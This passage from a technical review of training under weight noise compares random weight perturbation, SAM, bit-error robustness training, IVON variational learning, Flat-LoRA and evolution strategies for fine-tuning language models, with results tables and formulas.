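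| Setting | Li and colleagues | Jacobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise proportional to | Filter's norm | Filter's largest weight |
| Noise schedule | Rising | Constant |
| Augmentation | Crops, flips, Cutout | Crops, flips |
| Label smoothing | Not listed | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Network tested | Final epoch | Best epoch |

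Noise scaling is the strongest candidate. The last layers of a ResNet-18 have filters with 4,608 weights. If these follow a Gaussian distribution, a filter's norm is 68 times its typical weight, and its largest weight is about 3.9 times the typical one. Li and colleagues' noise scale of 0.01 multiplies the norm, which gives each weight an error of 68% of the typical weight, while Jacobson and colleagues' 0.03 multiplies the largest weight, which gives 12%. In the first layer, where a filter has 27 weights, the errors are about 5% and 7%. The two methods distribute noise very differently across the network, and Han, Kleesiek and Kamp's experiments suggested that the choice of layers matters.

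The overall amount of noise is a less likely explanation, because clean accuracy fell when Jacobson and colleagues raised their noise level above 0.03. The schedule alone probably can't explain the difference either, since RWP with rising noise still did worse than SGD on the almost error-free SONOS memory. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, should, if anything, have reduced RWP's advantage, because Bisla and colleagues gained most from averaging when they used no augmentation.

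Label smoothing and weight decay remain possible causes. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, so it may already provide some of RWP's benefit. Weight decay considerably changed the effect of noise in Han and colleagues' experiments, but their noise had a fixed size, while the noise here shrinks with the weights. Choosing the best epoch should matter little because clean accuracy rises until the end of training.

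RWP did not always help in Li and colleagues' own experiments. It scored slightly below SGD on two of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and it made no difference to a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Changing one setting at a time would show which settings matter.

### Random and adversarial bit errors

Weight errors occur in digital chips too. Lowering the memory's supply voltage saves energy but flips some of the stored bits. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that tolerating errors in 1% of a network's bits can save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. An attacker can also flip chosen bits, so the worst case is a practical concern.

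When deployed weights are noisy, worst-case errors can also change a network's outputs far more than random errors of the same size. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every final-layer weight changes by at most $c$, the difference between two class scores changes by at most $2c\,\|z\|_1$, where $z$ is the layer's input. With 512 inputs of size 1 and $c = 0.001$, that limit is 1.02. Independent errors of $\pm0.001$ typically change the difference by only 0.03.

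Stutz and colleagues trained networks against both random and adversarial bit errors. Their random method works like mixed RWP, but with random bit flips instead of Gaussian noise and the same minibatch for both gradients. Their adversarial method uses gradient ascent to choose up to 160 bits to flip. The table gives the percentage test error on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of 80 attacks. All three networks used weight clipping.

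| Bits the attacker may flip | Clipping only | Random training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 20.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| 320 | 60.8 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| 480 | 79.1 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| 640 | 83.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 |

Random training did about as well as adversarial training at two of the four attack sizes. It did so by using far more errors, about 880,000 random flips per step, just as Gaussian noise needs a much larger radius than SAM. But this did not work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where an attack with 160 flips caused 69.9% error after random training and 28.3% after adversarial training.

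*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that training against adversarial weight changes also improves robustness to random noise and to rounding of the weights.

Clipping helps because a network with small weights must spread its computation over more of them to reach high confidence, so an error in any one weight matters less. To test this explanation, Stutz and colleagues added label smoothing, which removes the pressure for high confidence. With 1% of bits flipped at random, label smoothing raised the network's error rate from 13.1% to 29.4%. Jacobson and colleagues used the same amount of label smoothing throughout, which may have made their networks less robust, although they did not clip the weights.

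The bit-error experiments give little support to training with more noise than the chip will have. At a bit-error rate of 0.1% in testing, networks trained at 0.1% and at 1% had almost the same error, 4.98% and 5.02%.

Training on one fixed pattern of bit errors worked much worse than drawing new errors at each step. With 2.5% of bits flipped, a network trained on a single pattern had 7.4% error on that pattern and 61.6% on random ones. When the share of flipped bits fell to 1%, the error of a similar network trained without clipping rose from 7.9% to 14.1%, even on its own pattern. A network for many chips, or for one chip at several voltages, therefore needs training that averages over many possible bit errors.

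## Averaged objectives in language-model training

SAM's second gradient doubles the compute needed for training, which is hard to justify for large language models because their training runs are already so expensive. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, uses most of its data only once, so there is little generalisation gap for either objective to close. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a task, repeats small datasets, but it often trains only low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights fixed.

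Flatness can still be useful because a language model's weights usually change after pretraining. Fine-tuning updates them, and quantisation rounds them to fewer bits.

### SAM in pretraining

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with either SAM or AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They then fine-tuned each model and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on pretraining text.

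SAM's loss was similar to AdamW's or worse before fine-tuning, but SAM had a clear advantage afterwards. Fine-tuning models of 60 million weights on computer code to the same loss raised their pretraining loss by about 0.1 for SAM and 0.5 for AdamW. SAM models also degraded less when their weights were rounded to 4 bits or perturbed with Gaussian noise. SAM can therefore improve the average-case robustness that RWP targets.

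Watts and colleagues found that the second-order formula usually overestimated how much fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss. They also found that models trained with SAM had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, which is consistent with their reduced forgetting.

The SAM and AdamW runs used the same number of tokens, the word pieces a model reads, so SAM took about twice the compute. Training AdamW for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because AdamW models became more fragile as they saw more tokens. Using SAM only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate fell, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute.

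The researchers tested this lower-compute version on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, by training it on a further 50 billion tokens. The average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 with the standard recipe. The SAM model lost 22% to 35% less benchmark performance than the standard model after fine-tuning on three mathematics and instruction datasets, and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation. In their conclusion, the researchers report no improvement on a fourth dataset, about music, but elsewhere they claim a benefit on all four.

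A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting in the smaller models, without the second gradient computation that SAM requires. Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW but did not train with random weight noise. We found no matched comparison of SAM and random weight noise in language-model pretraining at any model size.

### Learning a noise scale for each weight

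Variational training learns how much noise to add to each weight. It minimises the averaged loss plus a divergence from a prior, the Bayesian objective described earlier. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made this practical for language models with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Each step works as follows:

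1. Add noise $\epsilon_i$ of scale $\sigma_i$ to each mean weight $m_i$ and compute one minibatch gradient at the noisy weights.
2. Multiply each component of that gradient by $\epsilon_i/\sigma_i^2$ to estimate the curvature for that weight.
3. Update running averages of the gradient, $\bar g_i$, and of the curvature, $h_i$, with a correction that prevents negative variances.
4. Move the mean by $-\eta(\bar g_i + \delta m_i)/(h_i+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay.
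5. Set the new noise scale to $\sigma_i = 1/\sqrt{n(h_i+\delta)}$, where $n$ is normally the number of training examples.

The second step estimates curvature from a single gradient. For one weight at distance $x$ from the minimum of a quadratic loss with curvature $a$, the noisy gradient is $a(x+\epsilon)$. Multiplying it by $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ gives an estimate whose mean is $a$. A single estimate is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 33 when $a = 10$, $x = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, so IVON averages the estimates over roughly 20,000 steps.

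Weights with high curvature get less noise. If $n$ is a million, the noise scale is 0.01 where $h_i+\delta = 0.01$ and 0.001 where it is 1. This changes what averaging penalises. The rise in the averaged loss due to one weight is about $\tfrac12\sigma_i^2h_i$, which is close to $\tfrac1{2n}$ for every weight whose curvature is well above $\delta$. Curvature enters through the divergence instead. Expanding the loss to second order and substituting the learned noise scales turns the objective into

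$$L(m) + \frac{\delta}{2}\|m\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \ln(h_i+\delta) + \text{constant}.$$

IVON thus penalises the logarithm of each weight's curvature instead of the trace. In the two-weight network with $ab = 1$, the two curvatures are $b^2$ and $a^2$, so for negligible $\delta$ their logarithms always sum to zero. Rescaling the layers then leaves the curvature penalty unchanged.

Shen and colleagues trained three models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, so lower is better.

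| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

IVON took almost the same time as AdamW, and its loss on the largest model was about 0.03 lower. The training loss showed the same trend, so much of the gain seems to come from better optimisation rather than a smaller generalisation gap. IVON also scales its steps differently from AdamW, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. The tuning may have favoured IVON slightly, since Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model.

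The fine-tuning results are weaker. On DeBERTaV3, which has 440 million weights, IVON beat AdamW on six of eight tasks and tied on one. But the AdamW scores published by DeBERTaV3's creators match or exceed IVON's on all eight, though Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores. On the smaller RoBERTa, IVON and AdamW each did better on four tasks.

### How learned noise could flatten the solution

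Shen and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat minima explains part of IVON's success. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* proposes that this preference comes from the instability that weight noise causes.

Take one weight at distance $x$ from the minimum of a bowl with curvature $\lambda$. After a step with learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ noise draws, its mean squared distance from the minimum is

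$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2x^2 + \frac{\eta^2\lambda^2\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The second term is the jitter from the noise. The step lowers the expected loss only if the sum is below $x^2$, which gives the lower stability threshold described earlier.

If the curvature is constant, jitter in the weights only raises the loss. In a network the curvature varies, so jitter also pushes the weights towards flatter regions. A displacement of $x$ along the direction of highest curvature adds about $\tfrac{x^2}{2}\nabla\lambda_1$ to the gradient, where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, and descending that gradient lowers $\lambda_1$. The push is stronger in sharper regions and with larger noise, because both produce more jitter. In a small network on CIFAR-10, noise with more extreme values than Gaussian noise reduced sharpness further and improved test accuracy.

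For IVON, the relevant curvature is that of the loss after the optimiser rescales each weight's step. In Adam, on which AdamW is based, the top eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian tends to stay near $2/\eta$. IVON kept it lower, but it rose again when the learned noise was reduced. The exact threshold for IVON is unknown because its noise and step sizes change together. The paper's own experiments also use image networks. It cites a 2.8% accuracy gain from variational fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2, but does not test whether lower sharpness caused that gain.

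### Random noise on the merged weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a change $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The model runs with the merged weights $W+BA$.

A solution can look flat when only the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ vary but be sharp in other directions of the merged matrix. Applying SAM to the adapters doesn't solve this. $B$ starts at zero and stays small, so SAM perturbs the merged weights by roughly $c\,(\nabla_W L)A^\top A$, where the scalar $c$ sets the perturbation's length. The rank of this perturbation is at most that of the adapter, so it still leaves out directions of the merged matrix.

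Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Flat-LoRA*, add random noise to the full merged matrix but train only the adapters:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L(W+BA+\epsilon)\big].$$

Each step draws one noise matrix and computes one gradient, as in plain RWP. If a row of the merged matrix has $k$ entries and norm $r$, each entry gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma r/\sqrt k$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, this is 5% of the row's root-mean-square weight, whatever the row's length. Without the factor $1/\sqrt k$, long rows would get far more noise in total. The noise scale rises during training.

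The method also uses less memory than SAM on the full weights, which has to store a perturbation for every entry. It stores the random number generator's seed and one norm per row, then regenerates the noise to remove it.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on T5-base, a small language model that had to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The table gives mean accuracy over three runs.

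| Method | Weights perturbed | CoLA | MRPC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | 82.87 | 88.56 | 1× |
| SAM | Adapters | 83.31 | 88.98 | 2× |
| SAM | Full matrix | 83.67 | 89.26 | 2× |
| Flat-LoRA | Adapters | 83.19 | 88.81 | 1× |
| Flat-LoRA | Full matrix | 83.61 | 89.59 | 1× |

With both SAM and Flat-LoRA, perturbing the full matrix gave higher accuracy than perturbing the adapters, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The full-matrix versions of the two methods were about equally accurate, so the clearest advantage of random noise here is that it requires less computation.

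Flat-LoRA's largest gains came on the small datasets, where overfitting is more likely. On MNLI, which is much larger, it changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points.

With Llama 2 7B, Flat-LoRA raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.5% to 60.7%. Memory use rose from 23.49 to 23.61 GB and training time from 7 hours 22 minutes to 7 hours 33 minutes. SAM on the full weights would need about 14 GB more to store a 16-bit perturbation of every weight. Li and colleagues did not run SAM on this model, and no matched comparison of SAM and random noise was found for fine-tuning at this scale.

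### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) average over weight noise without backpropagation. They add Gaussian noise to the weights many times, score each noisy model, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. If $R$ is the reward, the objective and its gradient are

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[R(w+\sigma\epsilon)], \qquad \nabla J(w) = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[R(w+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon], \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

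This is the averaged objective with a reward in place of a loss. The formula needs no derivative of $R$, because moving $w$ changes how likely each noisy model is but not its score. It therefore works when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a model with one weight receives a reward of 1 when the weight is positive and 0 otherwise, the reward is flat on both sides of zero, but its average over the noise is the smooth curve $\Phi(w/\sigma)$.

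*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives $2/\sigma^2$ as a limit on how fast the gradient of a reward averaged over random weight perturbations can change. At a noise scale of 0.001, that limit is two million, which is too loose to tell us much about how flat the solution is. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses low-rank noise matrices, which approach Gaussian noise only as the rank increases.

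In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune all the weights of language models, with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. Their main test was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. With Qwen 2.5 7B, ES reached 66.8% accuracy and GRPO at most 54.2%. ES also did best on the other six models.

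The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on the same task and got 75.1% with 100 steps of ES and 74.5% with GRPO.

Besides these results on reward, Qiu and colleagues claim that ES solutions are more robust to weight noise. They did not measure this in their language models, but cite a 2018 experiment on a network of about 167,000 weights. They also hypothesize that smoothing explains ES's success, but say this still lacks direct evidence.

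### Robustness of ES solutions to weight noise

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured the effect of noise directly. They saved versions of Qwen 2.5 7B while training it with ES on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, then perturbed each version 300 times at each of nine noise scales. Noise barely changed the original model's mean reward, but it clearly lowered the reward after 100 training steps and lowered it more after 500. On Sudoku, noise at the training scale of 0.001 lowered the reward to several standard deviations below that of the unperturbed model.

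After ES training, the model was more sensitive than the original to noise at the scale used in training. ES may still have raised the averaged reward, which can rise even if the unperturbed reward rises faster. The original model also had less reward to lose. But the result does not support the idea that ES leads to weights whose neighbours perform equally well.

Late in training with evolution strategies (ES), all 30 noisy copies of the model often scored below the current model, yet the model kept improving. To second order, noise lowers the reward on average by the usual trace penalty, $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q$, where $Q$ is the negative Hessian of the reward. In billions of dimensions, this drop is nearly the same for every copy, so ES cancels most of it by subtracting the mean reward before updating. The remaining differences between copies still show which directions are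 better.

This explanation accounts for the rising reward without any preference for flatness, since the trace of a quadratic is the same everywhere. A real reward's trace can vary, but the signal for lowering it would be hard to detect with 30 copies. Dailey and colleagues estimate that the update moves about 15,000 times as far in random directions as it does along the gradient.

They also show that ES needs large noise for a reason unrelated to robustness. Rewards vary erratically over very short distances, so small noise cannot reveal the overall slope. If $s$ is the size of these fluctuations, the best noise scale in their model is $(2s^2/\mathrm{tr}\,Q^2)^{1/4}$. On Sudoku, noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced more perturbed copies that beat the current model than 0.001 did, but training progressed much more slowly.

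The random part of each update also accumulates. With step size $\alpha$, $N$ copies and $d$ weights, a random walk ends about $\alpha\sqrt{Td/N}$ from its starting point after $T$ steps. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in turn, 100 steps each, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$. The formula gives a distance of 173, and they measured the same value. The table compares the final models on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and an instruction-following test (IFEval).

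| | Original model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from original weights | 0 | 173 | 1.84 |
| MMLU, % | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| IFEval, % | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

A distance of 173 is about 0.0027 per weight, nearly twice the noise scale of 0.0015 used in training. Most of this drift did little harm to performance on the trained tasks, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, but the MMLU score still fell. Averaging the reward on one task does not protect abilities that the reward does not measure.

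*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and not analysing this kind of loss thoroughly. Hoy and colleagues report that the paper found much more forgetting with ES than with GRPO in models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

Hoy and colleagues also moved the weights along each method's update direction. Scores on the two general tests fell faster along the GRPO direction than along the ES direction, which behaved much like a random direction. This does not show how well the two trained models tolerate the same noise. A direct test would add equal Gaussian noise to an ES model and a GRPO model with the same reward, but no published example has been found.
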